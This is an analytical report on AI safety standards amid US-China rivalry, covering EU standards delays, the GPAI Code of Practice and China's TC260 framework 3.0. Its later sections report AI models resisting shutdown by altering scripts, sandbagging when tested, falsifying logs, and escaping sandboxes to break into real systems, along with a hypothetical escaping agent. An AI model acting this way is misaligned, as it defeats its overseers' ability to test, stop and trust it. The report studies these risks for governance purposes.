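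The centre's publications are the clearest evidence of redirection. Its major public evaluations under the new mandate examined Chinese models and included American ones mostly for comparison. They showed that GLM-5.2 answers too many sensitive biology questions, but not whether an American developer's latest model was safe to release. Still, the reports became more useful for safety between 2025 and 2026, as their focus shifted from prices and Chinese Communist Party narratives to safeguards and exploit tests. This shift suggests that market position was not the centre's only purpose.

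So competition seems to have protected the centre's existence and technical work, but not its budget, independence or freedom to publish. The loss of freedom to publish probably hurts standards the most.

Proposals in Congress and elsewhere could both help and hinder frontier safety standards. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warned in November that Chinese models may differ from American ones in ways that ordinary evaluations can't detect, which is an argument for better tests. Remler (2026), in *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, opposes both banning Chinese models and ignoring their risks. A bill from October would have NIST write voluntary standards against distillation attacks, in which an outsider copies a model's abilities by collecting its answers. The bill's definition of the companies NIST would work with excludes those headquartered in China, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan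 Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards*. Such standards would protect American companies' investment and could also keep dangerous abilities from spreading to models with weaker safeguards.

### "Mutually Assured Deregulation" and the case for a lead

Abiri, a law professor at Peking University's School of Transnational Law, argues in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) that the idea of an AI race leads governments to put off safety rules and leaves everyone less safe. Abiri uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the underlying belief that each extra month of speed does more for national security than any reduction in risk through oversight. If both sides believe this, neither wants to accept a limit first, and international agreements become declarations without obligations.

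The belief rests on three assumptions, and Abiri disputes each one. The first is that a lead lasts. He cites a measure on which the gap between American and Chinese models fell from nine to two per cent in thirteen months. The second is that regulation slows innovation. He replies that clear rules reduce uncertainty and attract investment, and cites research on environmental rules, including a review that found their effects on competitiveness generally small. The third is that moving faster makes a country safer. He argues that deregulation makes cyberattacks and disinformation easier in the near term, spreads the ability to make biological weapons in the medium term, and later encourages countries to deploy systems they can't control.

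His second point is the weakest when applied to frontier AI safety standards. A threshold that stops a release is meant to cause delay, so evidence that cleaner factories stayed competitive is of little use in judging how much the threshold would harm competitiveness. His first point depends on the measure used. The figure he cites comes from a leaderboard on which people vote for the chatbot answers they prefer, whereas CAISI found that the American frontier has tended to stay about eight months ahead on harder tasks.

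The best reply to Abiri is that a lead gives the leading country time to make AI safe. Representative George Whitesides, a sponsor of the distillation bill, said that every month in which China can't steal American progress is a month "to build the safeguards this technology needs". *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls*, published in Transformer, adds that Chinese companies have much worse safety practices and tend to release their models' weights, so a Chinese lead would spread dangerous abilities more widely. Export controls on chips could also make an American lead last longer. DeepSeek's chief executive told investors that he needed 200,000 Huawei chips to train a frontier model, could get only 16,000, and expected the shortage to last at least three years.

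CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answers more sensitive biology questions than American models, which gives this reply some support. But the reply only justifies slowing China down, which doesn't require dropping safety rules at home. It also works only if the leading country uses its lead to work on safety. The ballots and comments for an ISO standard alone take 38 weeks, which would be longer than the American lead. National rules could be quicker. But in May 2026 Trump called off an executive order on AI safety over concerns about growth, according to Hsiao's newspaper, DIGITIMES, and the order he issued in June made testing voluntary.

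In August, however, five Democratic senators used competition with China to argue for more regulation. They wrote that secret and unpredictable limits on American models were driving customers to Chinese ones, and that a public testing framework set in law would make the United States more competitive.

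## 2023–2026: Delays in European AI standards as a comparison

The committee that writes standards for the EU's AI Act has been slow, even though neither China nor the United States has a vote in it. Its first harmonised standard came out in October 2026, 18 months after the original deadline for the whole set. This suggests that rivalry between the two countries is not the main thing slowing AI standards.

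The requested standards are for "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, assesses credit or runs inside a medical device, and do not cover frontier models. The European case therefore shows how quickly a standards committee agrees without China, but not how it would handle weapons misuse or loss of control. The EU dealt with those risks in a separate code of practice, which took much less time.

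### Ten subjects and a moving deadline

The AI Act sets broad requirements for high-risk systems and leaves the detail to harmonised standards. Once the European Commission cites a standard in the EU's Official Journal, systems that follow it have a "presumption of conformity" with the requirements it covers. A regulator who doubts such a system then has to prove that it breaks the law, according to the Commission's *General FAQ* on the standards.

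On 22 May 2023 the Commission asked two organisations of national standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write standards on ten subjects: risk management, data quality, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment. Their joint AI committee, JTC 21, took on the work. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note updated in October 2026, records that CEN and CENELEC missed two successive deadlines.

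| Date | Event | Deadline or target at that point |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | The Commission makes its request | April 2025 |
| September 2024 | CEN and CENELEC warn of serious delays | April 2025 |
| June 2025 | The Commission replaces the request | 31 August 2025 |
| October 2025 | CEN and CENELEC adopt emergency measures | End of 2026 |
| October 2026 | The Commission cites the first standard | End of 2026 for the rest |

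The August 2025 deadline was unrealistic from the start. The European Commission set it only ten weeks in advance, in its *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025). Two months earlier, Kroet (2025) had reported in *EU standards bodies flag delays to work on AI Act* that the two standards bodies expected to finish in 2026.

CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes the emergency measures. A small group of experts already active in the committee would finish six of the most delayed drafts, and the working groups could then comment. All national members could still vote and comment at the enquiry stage, but a draft that passed would skip the final vote, and the committee would deal with any comments in the next edition. The ISO rule for skipping the final vote is stricter, since it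 requires a text without technical changes. According to the law firm CMS, several committee members warned that the measures could undermine consensus.

EN 18286, on quality management, was the first standard to come out. The Commission announced its citation on 19 October 2026, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*. *Horizon Scanner* (2026), a bulletin from the law firm Arthur Cox, confirms that the standard gives a presumption of conformity with Article 17 of the Act, which requires a quality management system. The other nine subjects still had no harmonised standard that month. The Commission's request expires on 28 February 2027, so if the remaining drafts are more than two months late again, the Commission will probably have to extend it or issue another.

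### Forty-one months and thirty-eight

EN 18286 is the closest European counterpart to ISO/IEC 42001, since both specify how an organisation should manage its AI work. EN 18286 took almost 41 months from the Commission's request to citation. ISO/IEC 42001 took 38 months from project approval, in a committee where China and the United States both had a vote.

These periods have different starting points and cover different tasks. Unlike ISO/IEC 42001, EN 18286 has to match a law, and the EU did not publish the final text of that law until July 2024, 14 months after the request. The standard took 27 months from that publication. The comparison can't rule out that rivalry delayed SC 42, because a committee of friendly countries might have finished 42001 sooner. But a committee without China was no faster, so taking three years or more is not in itself a sign of obstruction.

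Some of the European delay arose because the original timetable was short. The Commission allowed 23 months for all ten subjects, whereas ISO and the IEC allow 36 months for one standard to reach the approval stage.

Europe might have saved time by using 42001 for quality management. An agreement between CEN and ISO lets European bodies adopt international standards in full, and iTeh Standards' *CEN/CLC/JTC 21* lists SC 42's standards among those the European committee should consider. But the Commission decided that 42001's goals and definitions did not fit the Act, which is about harm to people's health, safety and rights rather than risks to an organisation's own objectives. In its June 2025 decision, the Commission told CEN and CENELEC not to base standards for the Act on ISO or IEC texts unless those texts were compatible with the Act's purpose and the EU's values.

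### What slowed the work

The Substack newsletter adamleonsmith, in a post that treated adoption in 2026 as still to come, attributes the delays to the number and complexity of the standards, the standards bodies' limited resources and a timetable that was tight from the start. It also mentions requirements in the Act that no existing international project covered.

The legal requirements made the standards harder to draft. Where possible, the standards must include objective criteria that a tester can verify, and they must reduce risks to fundamental rights as well as to health and safety. Engineers have much less experience measuring whether hiring software respects someone's rights than measuring whether a lift cable will hold. The standards must also reflect the "state of the art", which the June 2025 decision defines as what experts accept as good practice on the basis of consolidated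 findings, but much of AI has little settled practice to write down. The decision cited the "technically complex and novel" subject matter as the reason for a new deadline.

The **shortage of experts** seems to have been a shortage of people with time to write. JTC 21 had more than 200 registered experts by January 2025, and the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) counts about 200 participants from 22 European countries at the committee's plenary that November. Yet the emergency plan relied on a few experts who were already active. The EU pays for some participation through StandICT.eu, its main programme for experts on digital standards, which has given over €7 million to more than 900 people, or somewhat under €8,000 each. That could cover travel and a few weeks' work, but not years of drafting. The money also did not all go to JTC 21,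 which had the most urgent work, because much of the programme's purpose is to get Europeans into leading positions in international standards bodies.

The dispute between industry and civil society is well documented, but few sources describe how it affected the timetable. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that monitors lobbying, found that corporate interests supplied 56 per cent of the experts on France's national AI committee, 50 per cent on the United Kingdom's and 58 per cent on the Netherlands'. Euronews (2025) reported these figures, along with a comment from JTC 21's chair, Sebastian Hallensleben, that standards bodies tend to focus on process rather than a specific outcome. He warned that a system could carry the CE mark, the sign that a product meets EU rules, and still discriminate.

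In its reply to the campaign group, the European Commission (2025) acknowledged that industry had a majority but called this "a functional feature" of technical standards. The group then filed a complaint with the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions, alleging that a few large companies dominated the work. The Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reported on 27 November 2026 that the Ombudsman had requested more openness about how the standards bodies work. The complaint was about who writes the standards and how much the public can see, and it does not show that either side held up a draft. Disagreement probably did add to the delay, since the newsletter post lists building consensus in such a large and diverse committee as one of the causes.

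The Commission, CEN and CENELEC, and the Parliament's researchers do not list China among the causes of the delays. Most of the causes they give would also affect a committee writing a frontier AI safety standard. That committee would need scarce specialists to agree on tests for which practice is even less settled.

### Europe is not fully separate from the rivalry

Chinese companies could still have taken part. Experts join JTC 21 through their national standards body, so a Chinese-owned company with a subsidiary in Germany, for example, could put an employee forward there. It is hard to find out how many did, because when Corporate Europe Observatory asked the European Commission for the experts' affiliations, the Commission replied that it held no documents showing them, according to its answer to the Ombudsman. There is no public evidence that employees of Chinese-owned companies delayed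 a European draft, but outsiders could not check this without a list of the experts' employers.

Geopolitical concerns had also affected the European rules before the AI request. In December 2022 the EU adopted Regulation 2022/2480, a reform proposed with the Commission's standards strategy. Under the regulation, only national standards bodies can decide whether to accept the Commission's requests, start projects, and adopt, revise or withdraw the resulting standards. This changed little in CEN and CENELEC, where national bodies already made those decisions, but it reduced the influence of Huawei and American companies in the telecoms institute ETSI.

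The Commission addressed its AI request to CEN and CENELEC alone and asked them to take ETSI's work into account "as appropriate". The June 2025 decision does not explain this choice. If the Commission left ETSI out because it distrusted foreign companies, rivalry may have contributed to the delay by keeping out an organisation with useful experts. But a third organisation would also have brought more interests to reconcile.

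Europe also relies on SC 42, the international committee, for some of the material in its standards. If US-China rivalry prevented SC 42 from writing a standard that Europe could have adopted, JTC 21 had to write one from scratch. But the public reasons for not adopting ISO/IEC 42001 concern its fit with EU law, and agreement between the American and Chinese delegations would not have changed that.

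### The high-risk rules move to 2027 and 2028

The delay in the standards helped to postpone some of the law's rules. Rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment and credit scoring were due to apply on 2 August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products such as lifts and medical devices on 2 August 2027. The Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the first set by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, and the second by 12 months, to 2 August 2028.

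According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the recitals of the new law attribute the postponement to late standards and delays in setting up national authorities. Companies could legally have complied without harmonised standards, but they would have had to interpret the broad requirements themselves and would have had no presumption of conformity, which gave industry a strong argument for delay. IAPP's *European Commission misses deadline for AI Act guidance on high-risk systems* quotes Chamber of Progress, an American technology trade group, which wanted enforcement put off until the guidance and standards were in place. American and European businesses both asked for a delay, though some presumably objected to the rules themselves as well as to the missing standards.

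The Commission had proposed linking the new dates to when standards became available, with the later dates as a limit. The Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates instead. That was probably safer, because under the Commission's version each finished standard would have brought enforcement closer, and industry experts hold a majority in the committee that writes the standards.

The Omnibus did not postpone the duties of companies that develop general-purpose models. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine the companies since 2 August 2026.

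### The Code of Practice

The AI Act provided for a code of practice to help developers of general-purpose models comply while there were no standards for them. The Commission had still not requested any such standards by October 2026. Work on the Code began on 30 September 2024 with nearly 1,000 participants, and the Commission published the final version on 10 July 2025, just over nine months later. (The Code was late as well, since the Act had set a date of 2 May.)

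| Document | Time | Who settled the text | Did China have a vote? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | 38 months | National bodies in ISO and the IEC | Yes |
| EN 18286 | 41 months | European national bodies, subject to the Commission's review | No |
| Code of Practice | 9 months | Independent experts chosen by the Commission | There was no ballot |

The last two rows are the more useful comparison, because both documents come from the EU and China had no vote on either. The Code was faster because the Commission had independent chairs write the text, take comments on three drafts and make the decisions themselves, so the text did not need a two-thirds majority. The chairs could also borrow from the frontier safety frameworks that developers had already published.

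The Code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. Its ten commitments cover most of what ISO/IEC 42001 leaves out:

| Commitments | What the developer agrees to do |
|---|---|
| 1 | Write a safety and security framework and keep it up to date |
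| 2–4 | Identify and analyse systemic risks, and decide whether they are acceptable before going ahead |
| 5–6 | Put safeguards on the model and protect its weights from theft |
| 7 | Send the EU's AI Office a report on the model before releasing it |
| 8 | Assign responsibility for risk and provide the staff, money and computing power to manage it |
| 9 | Report serious incidents, within 2 to 15 days depending on the harm |
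| 10 | Keep records and publish summaries where necessary |

METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, turned these commitments into a template, *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025). It shows that developers must always analyse four risks: cyber offence, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. For each risk, they define tiers of capability, including at least one that their models have not yet reached, and state which safeguards each tier requires. The Code does not fix the tiers. METR suggests one for a model that succeeds half the time at hacking challenges that would take a typical human expert eight hours, but tells developers they can choose others.

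The developer in the ISO/IEC 42001 example could therefore still propose 15 successful attacks in 20 as its limit. But it could not leave cyberattacks out of its assessment, and it would have to justify the limit in a report to a regulator that can fine companies for breaking the Act.

Open-weight competition also affects the duty to protect model weights. According to METR's template, this duty does not apply to a model that is less capable than an open-weight model already on the market. The exemption makes sense because a thief would gain little from the weaker model. But each advance in open-weight models, many of them Chinese, reduces the number of closed models whose weights developers must protect under the Code.

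The speed had some drawbacks. The Code is voluntary, and following it does not give the presumption of conformity that comes with a harmonised standard. Some of the wording was also unclear. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published more than a year after the Code, is a legal analysis of Commitment 8 alone. It concentrates on how companies should divide four roles (overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance) because developers most needed clarification on this. A slower process might have settled the point earlier, although formal standards need interpretation too.

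About two dozen companies had signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI by August 2025, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. No Chinese developer had signed. A Chinese company that offers a model with systemic risk in the EU has the same legal duties as the signatories, but has to find another way to show the AI Office that it meets them.

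## 2026: China's third safety framework compared with Western ones

On 14 September 2026 TC260, China's cybersecurity standards committee, released version 3.0 of its AI safety framework. It describes models deceiving their testers, refusing to shut down and breaking out of test environments, risks that also worry American and European developers. The two sides never negotiated a common text, so comparing the framework with Western documents helps show how similar safety standards can become while governments compete over them. The Chinese and Western documents now list much the same risks, but the two sides have not agreed on tests, largely because nobody has a settled test for loss of control.

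### Loss of control as a present defect

The first two versions treated loss of control mainly as a risk from future AI, according to NDTV's *How China Is Tackling The Threat Of AI Escaping Human Control*. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) also lists it among ordinary model defects, alongside made-up answers and malicious instructions hidden in a model's input. To finish a task, a model may take system permissions or outside resources without authorisation and get around protections. It may also deceive evaluators, hide its real abilities or refuse a user's instructions.

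A box in the text gives three examples, which TC260 attributes to industry reports. Some models kept working after a user told them to stop, by changing or disabling the shutdown script. Others recognised that they were being tested and deliberately did worse, or concealed what they had done, to get a better evaluation. In the third example, models trying to raise their test scores exploited flaws in the test environment, escaped from it and broke into real systems. This third example closely matches an incident in July, when OpenAI's agents left a security test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, though the box names neither company. TC260 concludes that such behaviour makes it harder to interrupt a model and harder to trust a safety evaluation.

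The preface discusses self-improvement more cautiously. TC260 sees signs of a "self-accelerating" trend, in which models improve themselves and each improvement speeds up the next. It asks whether the technology's speed and direction could exceed what humans can foresee and control, and calls for vigilance.

TC260's third framework gives AI agents their own category for the first time. It sorts their risks into four groups: misuse of identities and permissions, faulty planning, compromised tools, and corrupted or stolen memory. Most of these could happen to any badly secured software. A later section on cybersecurity covers a less familiar risk, that an agent with a legitimate task might form the intention to attack a system by itself and then do so, in serious cases causing large-scale incidents without warning. The hijacking tests run by the American centre CAISI don't cover this risk.

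TC260 is also more direct about open-weight models than it was in 2025. It acknowledges that users can remove, weaken or bypass the models' safeguards, and that a developer cannot fix every copy. In the same paragraph, it criticises closed models for safety rules that are opaque and hard for outsiders to audit. Pairing these criticisms suits Chinese developers, many of whom release their weights, but both are accurate.

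The framework's opening principles make innovation and development, not safety, the "top priority". They then call for research on agreed norms for responding to catastrophic AI risks.

### Guidance now, a mandatory standard for agents later

Version 3.0 is guidance rather than law, but regulators can use it as a yardstick when they deal with a company, Wen Yuheng, a law scholar at China University of Political Science and Law, said in state broadcaster CCTV's *新闻1+1* interview (2026). He added that following it might also win a company more trust from customers. Regulatory use could matter a good deal in China because the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which enforces the rules on AI services, also guided the drafting. 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), the official notice, lists one of the CAC's technical centres among the drafters.

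Rules for agents are moving faster towards legal force. The work began months before the July incident, after Chinese cybersecurity authorities had issued several warnings about OpenClaw, an autonomous agent. TC260 made agent safety one of six priorities for AI safety standards in its 2026 work plan. That spring it published a 90-page report, which Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* summarises. The report identifies 11 threats to an agent's perception, planning, memory and actions, most of them practical, such as data leaks and unauthorised use of tools. It also recommends limits on an agent's autonomy and ways for people to intervene.

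TC260 proposed eight standards in the report and prioritized six for the next one to two years. The six include standards for testing an agent's security, connecting agents to one another, having several agents work together, and classifying agents' uses by risk. A basic security framework heads the list, and Concordia expects it to come first.

In May 2026 the CAC, the economic planning agency and the industry ministry issued a joint policy on agents. The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, a Reuters story, reports that the policy lists "operational loss of control" as a security risk. Under the policy, developers must get better at discovering, interrupting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour. Users should know what an agent decides by itself and keep the final decision.

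These are part of a set of "implementation opinions", as the translation edited by Sinocism shows, although Reuters describes them as requirements. Chinese ministries usually use opinions to set a direction for officials and companies and leave specific duties and penalties to later rules. The policy's stated purpose is to promote the use of agents as well as regulate it.

The mandatory national standard on agent safety could go further. Most Chinese AI standards, including the tests for generative AI, are formally voluntary. Chinese law forbids companies to sell products or provide services that fail a mandatory standard, so this one would bind developers without any link to a filing procedure. Brian Tse, the head of Concordia, told Reuters it would be the first of its kind in the world. (Concordia belongs to TC260's new working group on AI safety, so Tse knows the work well but is not a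 detached observer.)

Drafting has only begun, and it is hard to tell from a standard's title how strict it will be. A standard that only requires developers to have a shutdown procedure would resemble ISO/IEC 42001, whereas a frontier AI safety standard would, for example, require testers to try the shutdown 100 times on an agent with a reason to avoid it, and set a maximum number of failures.

### One escape under four documents

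Suppose a developer tests an unreleased agent on a closed network. The agent recognises the test and deliberately fails several tasks, which makes it look weaker than it is. It then finds a misconfigured connection and reaches an outside server. Staff discover this in the logs the next day.

Four documents would treat the case differently. The first is version 3.0. The second is the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide that the American agency NIST published in 2023 and organised around four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. The third is the safety and security chapter of the EU Code of Practice, which Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces. The fourth is the February 2025 edition of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, which is useful here because it has levels specifically for this risk.

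| | TC260, version 3.0 | NIST | EU Code | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definition of loss of control | A model breaks rules, takes permissions, deceives testers or refuses instructions | None; covers systems that act outside their intended use | People can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model | A model understands its situation and evades oversight well enough to undermine human control |
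| Test | Developers check safety during training | Regular safety evaluation, by a method the organisation chooses | Evaluation of this risk for every model the chapter covers | Evaluation of awareness of its situation and of stealth |
| Threshold | Five risk grades, based on use, intelligence and scale | The organisation's own risk tolerance | Tiers the developer sets, at least one not yet reached | Two levels, set by the company |
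| Response | Restrict permissions, require human approval for risky actions, prepare for emergencies | Be able to switch the system off; stop while catastrophic risk is present | Apply the safeguards for the tier; do not proceed if the risk is unacceptable | Monitor the model's reasoning automatically; safeguards for the higher level still under research |
| Outside check | Third-party verification and spot checks by regulators | Independent assessors, or staff who did not build the system | Independent evaluators, with exceptions, and a report to the AI Office | At the company's discretion |

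Version 3.0 describes the escape most closely, since everything the agent did appears in the list or the box. Its appendix on agents contains the most practical advice. According to OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, a Korean commentary, developers should give each agent its own identity and the fewest permissions it needs, and require human approval for high-risk operations. When they retire an agent, they should cancel its credentials and stop any processes it left running. The commentary compares this to managing staff from hiring to departure. In the example, tight permissions might have prevented the escape, and under the clean-up rule staff would look for anything the agent left on the outside server.

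The grade is harder to work out, because the scale of use still counts and an unreleased agent has hardly any users. The developer would not know from the framework alone whether it had to stop the project.

NIST's framework helps the developer least with this risk. Its 2024 supplement on generative AI lists 12 risks, including access to information about weapons, but not loss of control. The developer could still treat the escape as behaviour outside the intended use and deactivate the agent. It could also decide that the escape fell within its risk tolerance.

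Under the EU Code, a developer that signed the chapter would have to include the escape in its assessment, decide which tier the agent had reached, and explain to the AI Office why the remaining risk was acceptable. It would have to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, a category that includes a model copying its own weights to another computer. But each developer writes its own tiers, so two signatories could put the same agent in different ones.

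The Google DeepMind levels depend on whether the company can rule out that a model would significantly undermine human control. An agent that recognised a test and hid its abilities would probably reach the lower level, at which the company plans to monitor the reasoning the model writes out before acting. At the higher level, monitoring no longer gives enough assurance, and the framework describes safeguards for that level as a research problem. The definition is the most exact in the table, but the planned response is incomplete. The company also makes the judgement itself and bears the cost of a delay.

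None of these thresholds is a test score that a second laboratory could check. An ISO committee that wanted to combine the documents could take a definition from the EU Code, a list of behaviours from TC260 and an account of stealth from Google DeepMind, but it would have to write the test itself.

### How far the documents have converged

The **risks named** in Chinese and Western frameworks are now very similar. TC260, the EU Code and several Western developers all cover deception, resistance to shutdown, self-improvement and autonomous cyberattack. The main exception in the table is NIST's framework, written early in 2023, which has no separate heading for loss of control. CAISI's later mandate also omits the subject. China's official documents are therefore closer to the EU's on loss of control than American ones are.

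The **procedures** overlap partly. Every document in the table calls for organisations to assess risk throughout a system's life, assign responsibility, and keep the ability to intervene. These are standard parts of risk management, and both countries had already adopted them with ISO/IEC 42001. Agent identity is a better example of recent convergence. CAISI's agent initiative includes research on it, and China has issued a standard on it, GB/Z 185-2026. If an agent from one country calls a service in the other, both sides will need to know whose agent it is, so there is some of the same commercial incentive to agree that produced a common 5G standard.

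**Tests** have hardly converged. China's detailed tests for public chatbots still concern the 31 content risks in the 2025 standard. In 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), published after the framework's release, Wang Zhiwei, an official at the CAC's technical centre, which helped draft the framework, said China urgently needed regular professional testing for contaminated training data and backdoors in open-source components, and of the strength of safeguards. In the same report, Li Yangchun, of another drafting body, described a system in which companies assess themselves, third parties verify the results and regulators make spot checks, but this does not establish what the tests should measure.

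The allied testing network is hardly further along, since its July guide covers neither agents nor tests for deception. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), an international research agenda from the same month, includes loss-of-control assessment among its priorities, which suggests that how to do it still needs research. Deception makes loss of control unusually hard to assess. A tester who finds that a model can't escape has learned little if the model was hiding its ability, and publishing the test in a standard lets developers, and perhaps models, know what to expect.

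### Ideology, export controls and access to training

China's list of risks is much broader than the Western ones. According to OhmyNews, version 3.0 includes illegal information that threatens the state's ideological security, as well as "cognitive warfare", damage to cultural diversity and echo chambers. The security minister, Chen Yixin, had stated the political concern explicitly in an essay the day before the release. *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026) reports that the essay counted a threat to the country's political regime among six principal AI risks.

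Different rules on political content do not have to block a shared standard on severe risks. Governments could agree on how to test whether an agent obeys a shutdown command and leave political content to national law. The differences become an obstacle only if a single test has to cover everything called "safety", including political answers.

The clause on export controls is a more direct product of the rivalry. TC260 lists among the inherent safety risks of AI "certain countries" that use technology monopolies and export controls to block the supply of chips, software and services. The first version had a similar clause. The clause has a narrow technical justification, since a developer that suddenly loses software support may be unable to fix a flaw. But TC260 lists flaws and backdoors in chips and components separately, just above this clause, and here it accuses governments of acting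 maliciously. The United States could not accept such a clause in an ISO standard, and it would not help a tester decide whether a model was dangerous. OhmyNews reports that an appendix on trustworthy AI adds respect for national sovereignty and a right not to be forced to take sides.

The most important practical difference is who can inspect a lab while it trains a model. In September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies and giving them continuing access to training. His proposal also included checkpoints that would apply when a model showed specified dangerous abilities. Poe Zhao, a technology analyst, compares this with Chinese practice in *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*, published in The Indian Express. Under Version 3.0, developers should validate safety during training, but no outside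 evaluator has an enforceable right to be present.

China's binding rules on generative AI services let regulators inspect training data and algorithms, but those rules cover companies that offer a service to the public. A laboratory that used a powerful model only internally could fall outside them, and the agent in the example escaped during internal use.

This contrast between China and the West is not settled. Amodei's plan is a proposal, and Zhao stresses that it is not American regulation. The EU Code provides for outside evaluation of a model, which is much less than a permanent place for evaluators in the laboratory, and NIST's framework gives outsiders no right of access. Chinese state media have nevertheless attacked the wider campaign in which the idea appeared. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* quotes a China Daily editorial that called American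 executives' appeals for slower development a "coordinated play" to preserve US dominance. If Chinese officials came to see merit in embedded evaluators, they would now be adopting an idea from a campaign that their own press had described as hostile.

### What developers have done

The documents could converge without developers changing their practices. Concordia's Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform offers some evidence on this. It scores models from several countries on dangerous capabilities and on safeguards, and combines the two into a risk index. The index can therefore rise when a model becomes more capable, even if its safeguards are unchanged.

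Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported that the platform's assessment for the first quarter of 2026 found safeguards against misuse improving but safety on loss of control stagnating. An August update found that risk indices had risen severalfold and several models had crossed a key threshold. Concordia had launched a new version of the platform three weeks earlier, so a change in the tests may account for part of the rise. The scores also share the weakness that TC260 identified, since a model that hides its abilities will look safer than it is.

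The split between misuse and loss of control has a plausible technical explanation. Developers know how to train a model to refuse a request for a weapon, and testers can count the refusals. Nobody has an equally simple way to train or test an agent that might break a rule to finish its task. If this explains the stagnation, a new framework that includes the risk will change little until someone develops the tests.

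Some Chinese companies appear to be growing more cautious. Concordia's newsletter reported in September that Z.ai had released GLM-5.3 in stages, and in October that ByteDance had a new safety department and Moonshot had curbed cyber offence in its Kimi models. Z.ai's staged release came before version 3.0 of the framework, so the framework cannot have prompted it. In August, Moonshot's Kimi K3 got past the sandbox in which Britain's AI Security Institute was testing it. The problem described in TC260's box therefore applies to Chinese models too, although the best-known example is American.

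American developers also fall short of their safety frameworks in practice. OpenAI was one of the first companies to publish a frontier safety framework, yet its agents broke into another company's systems during a test. Comparing only the texts would make both countries' developers look better prepared than they are.

### Rivalry, shared science or actual incidents

Incidents probably best explain the timing. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that in late 2025 a major think tank close to the Chinese state acknowledged the risk of losing control of advanced AI but ranked it a medium-to-low priority, because it seemed unlikely in the near term. The break-in followed in July. On 1 September Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, called for particular vigilance about frontier models that bypass sandboxes and attack real systems. Two weeks later the framework included the same behaviour.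 OpenClaw had earlier influenced the rules for agents in a similar way, although the authorities were then mostly worried about ordinary security flaws.

The UN's scientific panel on AI also reviewed the July incident in its first brief, on 21 September, according to 青州广电's *面对AI“越界” 各国如何携手守住边界？* (2026). In 联合早报's *AI失控风险浮现 专家吁建立多层防线加强跨国合作*, Zhang Hongjiang, a visiting professor at Tsinghua University, called the incident quite shocking. He stressed that a model can do damage without malice, simply to complete a task. TC260 had described autonomous attacks in nearly the same way ten days earlier.

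Much of the framework's content came from science shared between China and the West. Its example of a model altering its shutdown script closely resembles experiments that Palisade Research, an American non-profit, published in 2025. Chinese researchers had also found related behaviour. A team from the Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications and China Mobile gave ten frontier models dilemmas in which only a harmful act would complete the task, and eight of the models misbehaved more than 65 per cent of the time. Agents that expected a shutdown falsified logs and hid errors. A Fudan University team found that weaker agents mostly caused harm through incompetence, while stronger ones learned to conceal their actions.

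The most likely reason the subject became prominent in September 2026 is that a real break-in persuaded officials to take seriously behaviour that researchers had already described. The science alone does not explain the timing, because the Palisade experiments were public before version 2.0 came out, and OhmyNews lists models that deceive evaluators or refuse to shut down among the elements that became prominent only in version 3.0.

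Rivalry is a weaker explanation for the convergence. TC260 did not name OpenAI in the box, though it would have had good reason to if it had mainly wanted to embarrass the United States. It also included the risks that Amodei and others were warning about, in the same week that China Daily attacked them, which would be unlikely if it had wanted to reject American ideas. The release came shortly before Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, where the two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. But TC260 has released each edition in September, so the date is weak evidence of a diplomatic motive.

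Competition did help to bring one risk to the attention of senior officials. Chen Yixin, China's security minister, wrote that American models such as Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber could seriously endanger the country's critical infrastructure. That fear is likely to make him support more work on AI-driven cyberattacks, which version 3.0 covers in a new section. But he proposed strengthening AI security in China. Better defences would protect Chinese networks from foreign models without requiring Chinese developers to test or hold back their own.

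## 2026: Competing organisations for AI rules

On 16 July 2026, two months before TC260 released its third framework, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to set up the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). The United States was already recruiting countries to Pax Silica, a group that aims to secure supplies of chips and AI technology. In September OpenAI asked Washington to lead the writing of global technical standards for frontier AI, and late in the year Britain's prime minister proposed a G20 agreement on keeping AI under human control. As far as public documents show, none of these efforts has yet produced a test or threshold for severe risks, though OpenAI's proposal comes closest to describing one.

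### The World AI Cooperation Organization

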